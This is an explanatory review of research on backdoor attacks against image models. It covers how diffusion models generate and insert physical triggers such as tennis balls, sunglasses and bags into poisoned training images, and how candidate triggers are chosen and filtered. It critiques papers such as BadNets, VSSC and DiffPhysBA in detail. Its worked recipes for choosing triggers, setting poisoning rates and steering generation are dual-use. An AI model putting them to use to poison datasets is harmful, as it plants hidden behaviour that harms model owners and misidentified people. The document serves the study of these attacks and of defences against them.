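# Diffusion models as a source of backdoor triggers: how candidates are generated and filtered, and whether they survive the physical world

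## What is a backdoor trigger, and why generate one with a diffusion model?

A backdoor in an image model is a hidden behaviour that the model learns in training and shows only when the input contains a particular pattern or object, called the trigger. When the trigger is present, the model gives an output that an attacker chose beforehand. Otherwise it sorts photographs or recognises faces about as well as a model without a backdoor. Attackers usually create a backdoor by data poisoning, which means slipping altered examples into the training data and leaving the training itself to the model's owner.

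Researchers have studied backdoors in image models since about 2017, at first with simple triggers such as a small square of bright pixels. Since 2023 several groups have used diffusion models, the kind of generative model behind text-to-image systems such as Stable Diffusion, to make triggers or insert them into training photographs. They do this mainly because an attack that has to work in front of a camera needs training pictures of a real object in many scenes, and taking those pictures by hand is slow and expensive.

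### Data poisoning in one example

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into ten kinds of animal (the numbers in this example are made up). Its training set holds 10,000 photographs, 1,000 of each kind. The attacker picks 500 photographs of animals other than cats, adds a tennis ball to each one and changes its label to "cat". These 500 are the poisoned images, and their share of the training set, 5%, is the poisoning rate. The owner, unaware of this, then trains the model as usual.

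Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce its total error, which here has two parts:

total error = Σ ℓ(f(x), y) over the 9,500 clean images + Σ ℓ(f(x′), "cat") over the 500 poisoned ones

where f is the model, y is the true label and ℓ measures how wrong an answer is. The animals in the poisoned images have little in common. What the images share is the ball and the label, so the easiest way to bring down the second sum is to treat a tennis ball as strong evidence for "cat". Nothing in the other 9,500 photographs pushes against this, as long as few of them happen to contain tennis balls. The finished model labels a photograph of a horse "horse". Put a tennis ball next to the horse and the label becomes "cat".

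To measure the attack, a researcher takes 1,000 new test photographs, 100 of each animal. Clean accuracy is the share the model labels correctly without the trigger, so 930 correct labels would be 93%. A model trained without the backdoor might get 94%, so the attack lowers accuracy by one point, which few owners would notice. For the attack success rate, the researcher adds a tennis ball to the 900 photographs that do not show cats and counts how many the model labels "cat". If it labels 810 that way, the rate is 90%.

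The false activation rate measures how often images are labeled "cat" for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. Suppose the backdoored model labels 18 of the 900 photographs (2%) "cat" when there is no ball in them, and a clean model, which has no backdoor, labels 27 of the 900 (3%) "cat" when the ball is present, because the ball hides part of the animal or otherwise disrupts the classification. A 90% attack success rate is much more meaningful against a background of 2 or 3% than it would be against one of 40%.

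Studies define attack success slightly differently, which can change the reported rate by several points. The survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, defines it over the whole test set. Taken literally, that includes images that already belong to the attacker's chosen class, so with ten equally sized classes even a clean model would "succeed" about 10% of the time. The survey does not list false activations among its common attack metrics, but some current work does report them. *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* (2026), a paper on models that caption images and answer questions about them, gives a "false-trigger rate" beside the attack success rate, at a poisoning rate of 5%.

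The tennis-ball attack is a dirty-label attack because the poisoned images have wrong labels, and anyone who checks can see that a horse is labeled "cat". In a clean-label attack, the poisoned images keep their correct labels, which makes them harder to spot but also makes it harder to train the backdoor into the model.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced this procedure in *BadNets* (2017). They copied a random share of the training images, added a trigger to the copies, changed the copies' labels to the one the attacker wanted, and trained on everything together. Because the copies are added to the originals, adding 500 copies to 10,000 images makes them 4.8% of the data. With handwritten digits and a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger, the backdoored network's error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09% of the digits with the trigger did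 not get the attacker's label. The attack still worked when poisoned images made up only 10% of the training data.

Their second test used photographs of American traffic signs with a sticker-sized image of a yellow square, bomb or flower pasted on. The model classified 90% to 94% of the stop signs with a sticker as speed-limit signs. Its accuracy on clean images averaged 87% to 90%, compared with 90% for a model without the backdoor. The researchers also found groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was present, which is fairly direct evidence that the model had learned a separate detector for it. The attacker in *BadNets* is stronger than the one in the tennis-ball example, because Gu and colleagues assumed that the attacker runs the training. In some of the digit experiments, they had to change the training settings to make the attack work.

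### Pixels in a file and objects in front of a camera

All of those stickers were digital triggers, pixels that the researchers wrote into an image file. To use one against a working system, an attacker has to change the file after the camera has taken the picture and before the model processes it. For a face scanner at a door or a camera on a car, that means breaking into the system first. A physical trigger is an object in the scene, such as a pair of sunglasses or a real tennis ball, so it appears in the picture without the attacker changing the file.

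Gu and colleagues tried this too. They stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The demonstration used only one photograph of one sign.

There are good reasons to doubt that digital triggers generally work in the physical world. Most early attacks used exactly the same pattern in exactly the same place in every image. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, showed that such attacks become far less effective when the trigger's position or appearance in the test image differs from the one in training, and with a real camera it always differs somewhat. Blur and compression can also wipe out faint patterns. An attacker can print a digital pattern and place it in the scene, but as Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Versatile Backdoor Attack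 with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers*, a printed patch tends to look out of place to people.

Researchers test triggers in the real world in two ways. In a print-and-recapture test, they print a digital image that already contains the trigger and photograph the print. In a physical-object test, they photograph a real scene that contains the trigger as a physical object. The physical-object test is harder because the trigger's position and lighting can vary, whereas a print keeps them as they were in the digital image.

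### Seven objects and 3,205 photographs

The first large study of physical triggers, *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (Wenger, Passanati and colleagues, 2020), shows how much work they require. To test attacks on face recognition, the researchers recruited ten volunteers, obtained approval from their university's ethics board and photographed each person with and without seven everyday objects, indoors and outdoors. They collected 3,205 pictures, 2,670 of which contained a trigger. They then followed the *BadNets* recipe, but assumed that the attacker controls only data. They fine-tuned three existing face-recognition networks at a poisoning rate of 25%, and repeated each attack with each of the ten people as the target.

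| Trigger object | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 100 / 98 | 96 / 90 | 98 / 90 |
| Sunglasses | 100 / 100 | 94 / 99 | 100 / 100 |
| Temporary tattoo, outline | 99 / 99 | 95 / 92 | 99 / 90 |
| Temporary tattoo, filled in | 99 / 99 | 95 / 93 | 99 / 90 |
| White tape | 98 / 98 | 81 / 94 | 95 / 97 |
| Bandana | 98 / 100 | 98 / 94 | 99 / 100 |
| Clip-on earrings | 69 / 92 | 85 / 63 | 58 / 89 |

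*Attack success rate / clean accuracy, in per cent, for three network designs. Without a backdoor, clean accuracy is 99 to 100%.*

Real objects can work as triggers. The paper calls their effect on clean accuracy negligible, which is true for VGG16 but understates the drop for the other two networks. On DenseNet, five of the six successful objects lowered clean accuracy by six to ten percentage points, enough to make an attentive owner suspect a problem. The attacks also required poisoning 15 to 25% of the training data, far more than the 5% in the tennis-ball example.

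The earrings failed because of their position. Face-recognition networks rely mostly on the middle of the face, and an earring hangs at the edge. When the researchers digitally moved the earrings onto the face, the attack success rate on VGG16 rose to 99%, and when they moved the bandana down to the neck, it fell to 72%. A trigger candidate, meaning anything an attacker considers using as the trigger, is therefore an object in a particular position. Attack success can also be misleading without clean accuracy. On DenseNet, the earrings reached 85% attack success, but clean accuracy fell sharply to 63%. Without a usable trigger, the model had learned to associate ordinary facial features in the poisoned images with the target, so it also misclassified many clean photographs as the target.

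False activations were a problem even for triggers that worked. Wenger and colleagues photographed their subjects in 26 other accessories, including hats, scarves, masks and headbands, and more than half of these set off the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time. The rate for the sunglasses backdoor was lower, about 20% on average, because three of the ten volunteers wore ordinary glasses in their clean photographs. The model was trained on these correctly labelled images and learned to distinguish ordinary glasses from the trigger. When the researchers removed those three people and trained again, all 15 pairs of sunglasses they tried set off the backdoor every time. How specific a trigger is depends on what else is in the clean training data, and an attacker who only contributes poisoned images has little control over that.

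In a smaller experiment in the study, the researchers cut the sunglasses and the bandana out of pictures, pasted them onto clean portraits and trained on the results. People wearing the real objects then set off the backdoor about as often as the pasted versions did, so an attacker may not need photographs of people wearing the trigger. Portraits are an easy case for pasting, because the faces look straight at the camera and sunglasses always go in the same place. Pasting a ball onto a lawn is harder, because someone has to get the size, light and shadow right in every picture.

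### Searching for triggers that are already there

The amount of work grows with the size of the dataset. Yang, La and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Synthesizing Physical Backdoor Datasets* that poisoning 5% of ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million photographs, would require staging and photographing 65,000 scenes. Scenes with people or animals would also need ethics approval.

Part of the Chicago team behind the face study looked for a way to avoid taking new photographs. Large public datasets already contain many photographs with two or more objects in them, which an attacker could relabel. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022), Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues treated a dataset as a network in which each kind of object is a node, and the link between two nodes is weighted by the number of photographs that show both. An object with many strong links is a trigger candidate.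 From its neighbours, the method keeps a group that seldom appear with one another, so that the model does not mistake one of them for the trigger. In Open Images, a large collection in which each photograph carries labels for several objects, jeans were a candidate because they often appear with guitars, motorcycles, umbrellas and skateboards. The attacker poisons the dataset by giving all the photographs with jeans the same wrong label.

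With a poisoning rate of 20% on Open Images, the models reached an attack success rate of 68% and a clean accuracy of 72%, compared with 79% clean accuracy for models without a backdoor. Without the step that separates the neighbours, attack success fell to 63% and clean accuracy to 58%. The abstract calls the models "behaviorally equivalent" to those trained on purpose-made photographs, as does the conference version, *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets* (2022). That is a stretch, because six of the seven objects achieved at least 98% attack success on VGG16, although classifying everyday scenes is also harder than recognising ten faces.

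A search of this kind can only find objects that people have already photographed. The researchers required at least 50 pictures with the trigger for every class they wanted to poison, which rules out most objects. They also excluded candidates such as hands, eyes, men and women, which appear in so many photographs that the backdoor would activate by accident. This leaves an attacker, or a researcher testing a defence, with objects such as jeans, chairs and wheels, which may not suit their purpose. Both would rather pick any object and add it to any photograph, which is roughly what a diffusion model lets them do.

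### How a diffusion model makes and changes a picture

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In training, a program takes a real image x₀ and mixes it with random noise ε, a little at first and then more and more until nothing of the picture remains. Chou, Chen and Ho, in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, review the standard version, in which a single formula gives the noisy image at any step t:

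xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

The number aₜ starts close to 1 and shrinks towards 0. At aₜ = 0.5, the picture and the noise are equally strong in the mixture. At aₜ = 0.01, the picture has a tenth of its original strength and nearly all the rest is noise. The network receives xₜ and the step number and predicts the noise ε. Its training error is the squared difference between the noise it predicted and the noise the program added.

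To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise. At each step, the network estimates the noise in the image, and the program subtracts part of that estimate and usually adds a little fresh noise. After many steps, the result resembles the training images but need not copy any of them.

Without further input, this process produces an arbitrary plausible image. To control the result, developers train the network on captioned images and give it a numerical encoding of the text at every step, which steers the denoising towards images that match the text. Researchers call this conditioning. Stable Diffusion uses conditioning and also runs the whole process on a compressed version of the image, which greatly reduces the computing needed, as *Is It Possible to Backdoor Face Forgery Detection with Natural Triggers?* (2024) explains. Compression can lose very fine pixel patterns, which matters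 for triggers.

The same loop can change an existing photograph. In one common method, the user marks a region, called the mask, and describes what should go there. At every step, the program resets everything outside the mask to the original photograph, with the amount of noise appropriate to that step, so the network fills in only the inside. Because the network processes the whole picture at once, the new object tends to match the surrounding light and perspective, unlike a pasted cut-out. Other image editing models need no mask and infer where the object should go from the photograph and a short written instruction.

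### Three jobs for the same tool

Most work since 2023 uses diffusion models to add a real kind of object, such as a tennis ball, to training photographs. Wang and colleagues, who describe themselves as the first to use generative models for physical triggers, built a pipeline in which other models propose the object and then check the finished image. Yang and colleagues extended it. *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (2024) applies an off-the-shelf image editing model to road scenes, and *DiffPhysBA* (2024) adds objects such as a bag to pictures of pedestrians. In all of these, the trigger is an object that already exists, and the diffusion model only removes the need to photograph it. Whether that works depends on the domain gap, the difference between the images a model is trained on and those it receives in use, because the backdoored model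 learns from generated tennis balls but must respond to a real one.

A diffusion model can also produce the trigger itself, as an abstract pattern that doesn't exist physically until someone prints it. In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) did this with a small wheeled robot that steers by camera and laser scanner. Their diffusion model learns a family of small patches, and the researchers print one and lay it on the floor in the robot's path. They wanted a family because the attacker controls only what the camera picks up, and a backdoor that depends on one fixed pattern may fail when the laser readings change from run to run. The domain gap here is between a patch on a screen and the same patch on paper, so success with printed patches is little evidence of how painted tennis balls would perform.

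Finally, a diffusion model can pass on a trigger that no one requested. If its training images were poisoned, it can reproduce the trigger in the images it generates, and a classifier trained on those images inherits the backdoor. *Data-Chain Backdoor* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) and *TEMPO-Diffusion* (2026) both explore this route.

Some papers with similar titles study a different problem, attacks that corrupt a diffusion model's own output. Chou and colleagues built a face generator that returns a picture of a cat whenever its starting noise contains a pair of eyeglasses, and *TooBad* (2026) looks for triggers that make such attacks work with less poisoned data. In these attacks, the harm is the generated picture itself, and no second model has to learn from it.

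## How are trigger candidates proposed and filtered?

Before adding a trigger to thousands of photographs, an attacker has to choose an object. It should look natural in every kind of picture in the dataset, and the image editing model has to be able to add it. In the 2020 face-recognition study, researchers chose sunglasses and bandanas by hand, which is manageable for portraits of ten people but much harder for a large collection of mixed scenes. Two pipelines try to automate the choice. In both, one model suggests objects, an image editing model adds them to photographs, and another model checks the results.

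### VSSC: start from the names of the classes

Wang, Chen and colleagues built the earlier pipeline in *Robust Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-Specific and Compatible Triggers* (2023). It is called VSSC after the four properties in the title. Its trigger is a visible, meaningful object that varies slightly between pictures and suits its surroundings. In 2024 they revised several steps and renamed the paper *Versatile Backdoor Attack*.

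The researchers first give GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, the names of the dataset's classes and ask for simple, real objects that could plausibly appear in pictures of every class without belonging to any of them. For FOOD-11, a dataset of 16,643 food photographs in 11 categories such as bread, soup and seafood, GPT-4 listed 14 candidates. It has not processed any photographs at this stage, so the list reflects general knowledge about what goes with food.

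An object can be a sensible suggestion and still be hard to paint. The second step therefore tries each candidate out. The image editing model adds it to a sample of photographs from every class, and GPT-4, which can also process images, checks the results. The score is the insertion success rate:

insertion success rate = edited sample images that pass the check ÷ sample images tried

In the 2023 version, an image passed only if a captioning model found both the new object and the original subject, because an editing model sometimes paints over the subject. That version chose the candidate object with the highest pass rate, while the revision keeps every object that reaches a threshold of 0.5.

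| Candidate for FOOD-11 | Insertion success rate | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Nuts | 0.86 | yes |
| Strawberry | 0.68 | yes |
| Herbs, blueberry | 0.62 each | yes |
| Red pepper | 0.38 | no |
| Candle | 0.33 | no |
| Leaf, mint | 0.29 each | no |
| Bowl | 0.24 | no |
| Lemon slice, flower | 0.19 each | no |
| Napkin, pink berries | 0.14 each | no |
| Ice cubes | 0.05 | no |

Ten of GPT-4's 14 suggestions failed, and it's hard to attribute this to implausible choices. A napkin fits beside almost any meal. Pink berries are as plausible on a plate as blueberries, but they passed less than a quarter as often. The pass rate seems to depend at least as much on what the editing model can paint as on what belongs in the picture, and Wang and colleagues expect better editing models to widen the choice of triggers. The rate also depends on the dataset, since a flower did badly on food, but a red flower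 was one of the two main triggers for their other dataset, photographs of 15 dog breeds.

The rates may be less precise than they look. The revised paper describes sampling 15 images per class, which would give 165 per object. But all of the 14 rates except the strawberry's match a multiple of 1/21 to two decimal places, which would be very unlikely unless most of them came from only 21 images each. With 21 images, a rate of 0.62 has a standard error of about 0.11, so herbs and blueberries exceed the threshold by only slightly more than one standard error.

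### The second check, with a worked example

After choosing an object, the researchers make the poisoned images and check each one too. They start with 1.5 times as many photographs as they need. If an edited photograph fails, the editing model tries again with slightly different settings, up to three times in all. Photographs that pass get the attacker's label.

The made-up animal classifier from the previous section shows how the two checks work together, using numbers that are also invented. The attacker wants to poison 500 of its 10,000 photographs. Suppose the editing model adds a tennis ball to 40 sample photographs and 28 of them pass. The insertion success rate is 28/40 = 0.70, so the attacker keeps the ball on the list. A collar passes in 16 of 40, a rate of 0.40, so the attacker drops it.

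To get 500 poisoned images, the attacker starts with 750 photographs. If each attempt is independent, a photograph yields a usable image with probability

1 − (1 − s)³

where s is the insertion success rate. For the ball this is 1 − 0.3³ = 0.973, so about 730 of the 750 photographs would work, far more than the attacker needs. An object with a rate of 0.05 would work in only 14% of them. The attacker would end up with about 107 poisoned images, a poisoning rate of roughly 1% when the plan was 5%.

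By the same formula, the collar would work in 78% of the photographs, or 588 of them. That's enough, so the 0.5 threshold seems to have rejected a usable object. But attempts are more likely to succeed on some kinds of animal than others, which a single average over the whole dataset doesn't show. Perhaps all 16 successes were dogs, cats, horses and cows, and the editing model never managed to put a collar on a fish. Trying the fish again would then achieve nothing, and the attacker would get about 300 poisoned images, all from four classes.

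Wang and colleagues built a dataset of ten classes, some animals and some vehicles. The editing model could put a collar on an animal but not on a car, and the attack worked well only for the classes where the model could add the collar. The model could add a red flower to both kinds of picture, though the flower looked out of place in some of the vehicle photographs. The researchers accept that if a dataset's scenes are very different, there may be no object that suits all of them.

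### Yang and colleagues: start from the photographs

A class name doesn't indicate what is in the background of a photograph. A book would suit a photograph of a dog in a living room, but not one of a dog in a lake. Yang and colleagues therefore replaced the language model with a visual question answering model, which takes a picture and a written question and returns a written answer. They used LLaVA, an openly available model, to name five objects that would be suitable additions to each photograph in the dataset. The pipeline then counts how often each object comes up for each class.

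The researchers' dataset had 18,741 training photographs of dogs, cats, bags, bottles and chairs. They chose a book as the trigger, which was among the five most frequent suggestions for all five classes. A table was among the top five for four classes. Other suggestions were specific to a class, such as a purse for bags or a mirror for chairs.

The researchers sort the candidates into three bands by how often the model suggests them. An object suggested for more than 50% of the images is too common, and one suggested for less than 10% is too rare. They recommend choosing one in between. Suppose, hypothetically, that the model processes 1,000 dog photographs and suggests a food bowl for 620, a ball for 240 and an umbrella for 30. The bowl (62%) is too common, the umbrella (3%) is too rare, and the ball (24%) is acceptable.

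### Why too common and too rare are both bad

Yang and colleagues argue against very common trigger objects because they would set off the backdoor by accident. A dog classifier with a food-bowl backdoor, for example, would often mislabel ordinary kitchen photographs, and its owner would soon notice. The ordinary glasses in the face-recognition study suggest a second reason, which is that the attacker needs more poisoned images to outweigh the clean, correctly labelled photographs that contain a common object.

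The argument against rare objects is that people may notice them in the data. If hundreds of dogs in a dataset are sitting next to umbrellas, anyone who scrolls through it will wonder why. But a rare object makes the backdoor easier to train, because almost no clean photographs contain the object and weaken its link to the attacker's label. An attacker who doesn't expect anyone to inspect the data therefore has little reason to apply the lower limit on how common a trigger object must be.

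The reasoning is sound, but the pipeline counts how often LLaVA suggests adding an object, not how often the object appears. If a food bowl is already on the floor, there is little reason to suggest adding another. An object could therefore appear in most of the photographs and still get a modest score, even though the upper limit is meant to catch such objects. Wenger and colleagues avoided this problem in their search for natural triggers by counting the objects that people had labelled in each photograph.

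The upper limit also excluded no objects in the published experiment, because no suggestion for any class got much above 40%. The researchers didn't train a model on an object that was too common to see what would happen. The limits of 10% and 50% are reasonable guesses.

VSSC sets no upper limit on how often a trigger object may already appear in clean images. It uses GPT-4 to list objects that commonly appear with the classes, then keeps those that the editing model can add to images. Nuts and strawberries both passed, although many desserts contain one or the other. At a 10% poisoning rate, ResNet-18 had a clean accuracy of 80.9% with the nuts trigger and 83.9% with the strawberry trigger. Food that already contained nuts could have activated the backdoor by accident and caused this gap, but ordinary variation between two training runs could also explain it.

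Yang and colleagues also tested a trigger they picked themselves, the tennis ball, which wasn't among the top five suggestions for any class. In models trained on edited images, it had an attack success rate of about 81% on photographs of real objects, compared with 66 to 71% for the automatically chosen book. This casts some doubt on how well the suggestion step finds good triggers, but it doesn't quite show that a person chooses better than the pipeline. The researchers added the book only to photographs for which LLaVA had suggested one, whereas they added the tennis ball to photographs at random, so the ball may have appeared in a wider range of scenes.

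### Ranking the finished pictures

For the final check, Yang and colleagues scored each image with ImageReward, a model trained on human judgements of generated images. It takes a picture and a short description, here one naming the main subject and the trigger object, and estimates how much people would like the picture, based on how well it matches the description and how convincing it looks. The usual measures of generated pictures, such as the Fréchet Inception Distance, compare a whole set of generated images with a whole set of real ones, so they can't be used to decide which individual images to discard.

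The pipeline ranks the images by this number and takes as many from the top as the poisoning rate requires. VSSC instead uses a pass/fail check, and tries again when an image doesn't contain what it should. With a ranking, the quality of the selected images depends on how many extra images are generated. Someone who needs 1,000 images can be selective after generating 5,000, but after generating only 1,100 has to accept nearly all of them, including any where the book is missing.

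Yang and colleagues list as limitations that some edited and generated images lack the trigger or even the main subject, and that others have unnatural parts that might make people suspicious. They show the highest- and lowest-ranked images side by side as evidence that ImageReward ranks them sensibly. This comparison provides little evidence about how well it ranks images near the cut-off, where the decision to keep or discard an image is made.

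The researchers also admit that LLaVA's suggestions can be illogical. They cite blankets and pillows for dogs, because dogs do not naturally appear with such things, though dog owners may disagree. LLaVA's top suggestion for dogs was a book, which is harder to defend, but the researchers used it. "Compatibility" is a rather subjective measure, since the researchers' judgments of what belongs with a dog differ from LLaVA's suggestions.

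### Does the filtering make the attack stronger?

The best evidence comes from the revised VSSC paper, which tested the attack with and without the final image check. With the check, attack success was up to 10.11 percentage points higher. That figure comes from digital tests only.

The check would produce such a gain by replacing failed insertions with images that do contain a strawberry. The strawberry's insertion success rate was 0.68, so roughly a third of first attempts fail. Without a check, the attacker relabels those failures too. Out of 1,000 supposedly poisoned images, about 320 would then have the wrong label and, in many cases, no recognisable strawberry. These images do nothing for the backdoor and may weaken it by training the model to assign the attacker's label to pictures without a strawberry.

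This is a real benefit, but it shows only that a trigger has to be in the picture for a model to learn it. The comparison changes both the number of usable images and their quality, so it doesn't show whether a natural-looking strawberry works better than an unconvincing one. Testing that would require training on equal numbers of convincing and unconvincing images that all contain the object.

The evidence for the first filter, which rejects whole objects, has a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues compare accepted objects with two that fell below the threshold, a food bag and a bowl. They describe 0.91% and 8.34% as the rates at which these two passed the check. That can't be true of the bowl, which has an insertion success rate of 24% in the paper's list of candidates.

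The figures make sense as the poisoning rates the researchers actually achieved. They were aiming for 10%, so they would have started with 15% of the training images and allowed three attempts on each. For the bowl, the formula from the worked example gives

15% × (1 − 0.76³) ≈ 8.4%

which is almost exactly the reported number. The food bag's 0.91% corresponds to an insertion success rate of only about 2%.

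On this reading, the food bag had less than a tenth of the poisoned images an accepted object would have had. Nearly any trigger would do worse with so few, so we can learn very little from the food bag about whether the filter picks better objects. The bowl is a fairer test because it had only about a sixth fewer poisoned images than an accepted object. In the 2023 version of the paper, halving the poisoning rate from 10% to 5% lowered the ResNet-18 attacks' success rate by just three or four points, so the bowl's shortfall should hardly matter.

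Bowls are also common in clean, correctly labelled photographs of soup, rice and noodles, so a bowl would probably make a poor trigger for food pictures even if the editing model painted it perfectly. Yang and colleagues reject very common objects for the same reason. A weak result for the bowl could therefore come from bad painting, the clean photographs, or both.

Of two accepted objects, nuts had a higher insertion success rate than strawberries and also a higher attack success rate. At a 10% poisoning rate, nuts reached 97.4% attack success on ResNet-18 and strawberries 94.8%. On VGG19-BN, another image classifier, the figures were 99.5% and 97.6%. This is the order we would expect from the filter, but it is weak evidence at most because there are only two objects and the gaps are two or three points.

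Yang and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on images chosen at random from the same batch, so their results don't show whether ranking with ImageReward raised attack success, lowered it or made no difference.

### A good picture is not the same as a working trigger

The larger problem is that none of these filters tests whether a model trained on the pictures will respond when a camera records the real object, as a physical attack requires. GPT-4 and the captioning model check whether the object is there and whether the picture makes sense, and ImageReward estimates whether people would like it.

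How natural an image looks does not reliably predict how useful it is for the attack. The red flower in VSSC's mixed dataset reached high attack success on vehicles as well as animals, even though it looked wrong in some of the vehicle pictures, so a stricter check on appearance would have removed images that worked. Yang and colleagues generated whole pictures from text instead of editing existing photographs. The generated pictures got better ImageReward scores, which the researchers took as a sign that people would be less suspicious of them. However, models trained on them classified only 56 to 64% of trigger-free photographs correctly, compared with 79 to 82% for models trained on edited images. The higher-scoring pictures also had a wider domain gap. Attack success with the real tennis ball rose, but the researchers attribute this to the generated balls being larger.

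Checking pictures one at a time also misses patterns that only show up across the whole set. If an editing model paints every tennis ball the same size and in the same soft light, each picture can pass, but the classifier can still learn to associate the trigger with soft light. Checking single pictures also doesn't show how much the real objects vary. Tennis balls look much alike, while books come in all colours and thicknesses. Yang and colleagues suggest this is why attack success dropped on real photographs for the book but not for the ball. Their selection step counts suggestions, not variety, so it could not rank the book lower for this reason.

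These checks also don't cover the trigger's position. The earrings in the face-recognition study failed only because of where they hung, so they would have passed all of these checks.

Other researchers choose poisoned images by their effect on the model. *Wicked Oddities* (2025) selects which training images to poison in a clean-label attack so as to raise attack success. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, by Dao, Doan and Wong, takes a related approach for physical objects, optimising the poisoned images for their effect on the model rather than their appearance. This is closer to the attacker's goal, but an effect measured on digital images may not hold when the trigger is a real object photographed by a camera.

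## How does a diffusion model put the trigger into an image?

Once an attacker has chosen a trigger, such as a tennis ball, the pipeline must still set the ball's position, size and lighting in each image. The simplest pipelines use the diffusion model to set all three. Others mark the region in advance, supply a picture of the object, or correct the model during generation.

### Editing a photograph or generating a new one

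In VSSC, the image editing model itself determines the trigger's position, size and appearance. Wang and colleagues prefer this to pasting because a pasted cut-out often looks unnatural, and because it looks the same in every picture, which can lead the classifier to depend on one exact appearance. An editing model paints a slightly different flower each time, in light and at an angle that suit the photograph. This exposes the classifier to some of the variation that a real camera produces. The method works with any editing model, and the researchers used several for different tasks.

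Yang and colleagues also consider an attacker who has no photographs to edit, only a list of class names. This could be someone who builds a new dataset and publishes it as bait in a field where data are scarce, like medicine. The attacker can generate every picture with a text-to-image model, both the dogs with tennis balls and the dogs without.

Image editing and text-to-image generation place the trigger differently. Editing keeps most of the photograph and fits the object in where there is room. In the edited images, the tennis balls were generally small and the books tended to end up in the background. A text-to-image model has no existing scene to preserve, and usually made the trigger object larger and put it in the foreground.

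Yang and colleagues attribute the higher attack success of generated images to the larger size of the triggers in them, which fits the results for the tennis ball but not for the book. At a poisoning rate of 10%, real tennis balls set off the backdoor in 92% of photographs after training on generated images, compared with 82% after training on edited ones. Real books set it off in 58% after training on generated images and 71% after training on edited ones, even though the generated books were also larger. The generated books did better only at higher poisoning rates.

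Generation also makes the whole training set synthetic. Editing passes only the poisoned images through the diffusion model, so at a poisoning rate of 10% the other 90% are ordinary photographs. A classifier trained on generated images learns what a dog looks like entirely from synthetic dogs, which helps explain why these models did so badly on real photographs. They scored over 99% on the study's standard test, but those test images were almost certainly generated too, since a classifier trained on synthetic dogs is unlikely to beat one trained on real dogs at recognizing real dogs.

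An owner who tested such a model on a few dozen real photographs would notice that it got about four in ten wrong. These errors also make the attack success rate harder to interpret. The attacker's chosen class was "dog", and if the errors were spread evenly over the four wrong classes for each photograph, the model would label about a tenth of the photographs of cats, bags, bottles and chairs as "dog" without a trigger.

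With editing, only the poisoned images go through the diffusion model, so any faint trace it leaves always appears with the attacker's label. A classifier could learn that trace instead of the tennis ball, and the backdoor would then work on edited test images but fail on photographs of a real ball. This doesn't seem to have happened with the tennis ball, since attack success was no lower on real photographs. Success did drop for the book, which could come from such a trace or from the variety of real books.

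### Fixing the place and the object

A written instruction gives little control over where a diffusion model places an object, which is a problem for a trigger like a shoulder bag that has to hang from someone's shoulder. *DiffPhysBA* deals with this problem in an attack on person re-identification, the task of finding the same person in pictures from different cameras. A re-identification model turns each picture into a list of numbers and ranks stored pictures by how close their lists are to the new picture's list. The attacker wants the model to mistake anyone who carries a purple bag for one chosen person. The study counts an attack as successful if that person appears among the ten best matches.

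The pipeline first runs a pose-estimation model to locate the body's joints, then uses the area between shoulder and wrist to set a rectangular box for the bag. The diffusion model receives the photograph, the box, a short caption describing the kind of bag, and a reference image that keeps the bag looking the same from one picture to the next.

This is nearly the opposite of VSSC's varied triggers, but both choices are reasonable. An attacker who plans to carry one particular bag benefits from training images that closely resemble it, while the classifier needs to learn from many different red flowers if the attacker wants any red flower to work.

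An ordinary text-to-image model has no input for a box, so the pipeline uses the method from *GLIGEN* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023). This method leaves the weights of an existing diffusion model unchanged and trains only the extra layers inserted into it. These layers receive the encoded coordinates of the box and an encoded description of what belongs in it, and mix both with the model's internal representation of the picture. *ReGround* (2024) explains the version in which the description is a few words of text. For the purple bag, the reference image replaces those words.

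*DiffPhysBA* also tested hats and shoes, which may not blend into the images as well as the bag. In digital tests on one re-identification model, attack success was 91% for hats, 94% for shoes and 96% for bags. Any poorer blending therefore reduced attack success only slightly, at least when the test images came from the same pipeline as the training images.

### Steering the denoising with a second model

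Even with a box and a reference image, the bag can look pasted on. Pedestrian pictures in re-identification datasets have low resolution, while the diffusion model learned from general-purpose images, most of them probably much sharper. It can therefore paint a sharp bag onto a blurry person. In a real surveillance picture, both would be blurry, so the mismatch widens the domain gap. Retraining the diffusion model on pedestrians with bags might fix this, but it would require collecting those pictures, which the attacker wanted to avoid.

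*DiffPhysBA* uses guidance instead. While the diffusion model removes noise, a re-identification model scores the picture, and the program uses the score to correct each step. The re-identification model expects a finished picture and not a noisy one, so the program first estimates what the result will look like. It does this by rearranging the formula for adding noise from the first section:

x̂₀ = Dec((zₜ − √(1 − aₜ) · ε̂) / √aₜ)

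Here zₜ is the noisy compressed picture at step t, and ε̂ is the diffusion model's estimate of the noise in it. As before, aₜ determines how much of the original picture remains. The decoder, Dec, turns the compressed picture back into a full image. The result, x̂₀, is the predicted clean image, which is a rough guess in the early steps and becomes more accurate as the noise disappears.

The program then calculates a loss L, which is high when the re-identification model fails to recognise the person in x̂₀. Its main component is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the person's true identity. This is about 0.11 when p is 0.9 and about 1.20 when p is 0.3. The loss contains one such term for the whole picture and one for each of several horizontal strips of the body, so damage to the legs raises the loss even if the head is unchanged. For pictures of faces, the loss includes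 another term that protects the face.

Finally, the program shifts the predicted noise:

ε̂′ = ε̂ + s(t) · ∇L(y, F(x̂₀))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ε̂′ | the corrected noise estimate, which the program uses for this step |
| ε̂ | the diffusion model's own noise estimate |
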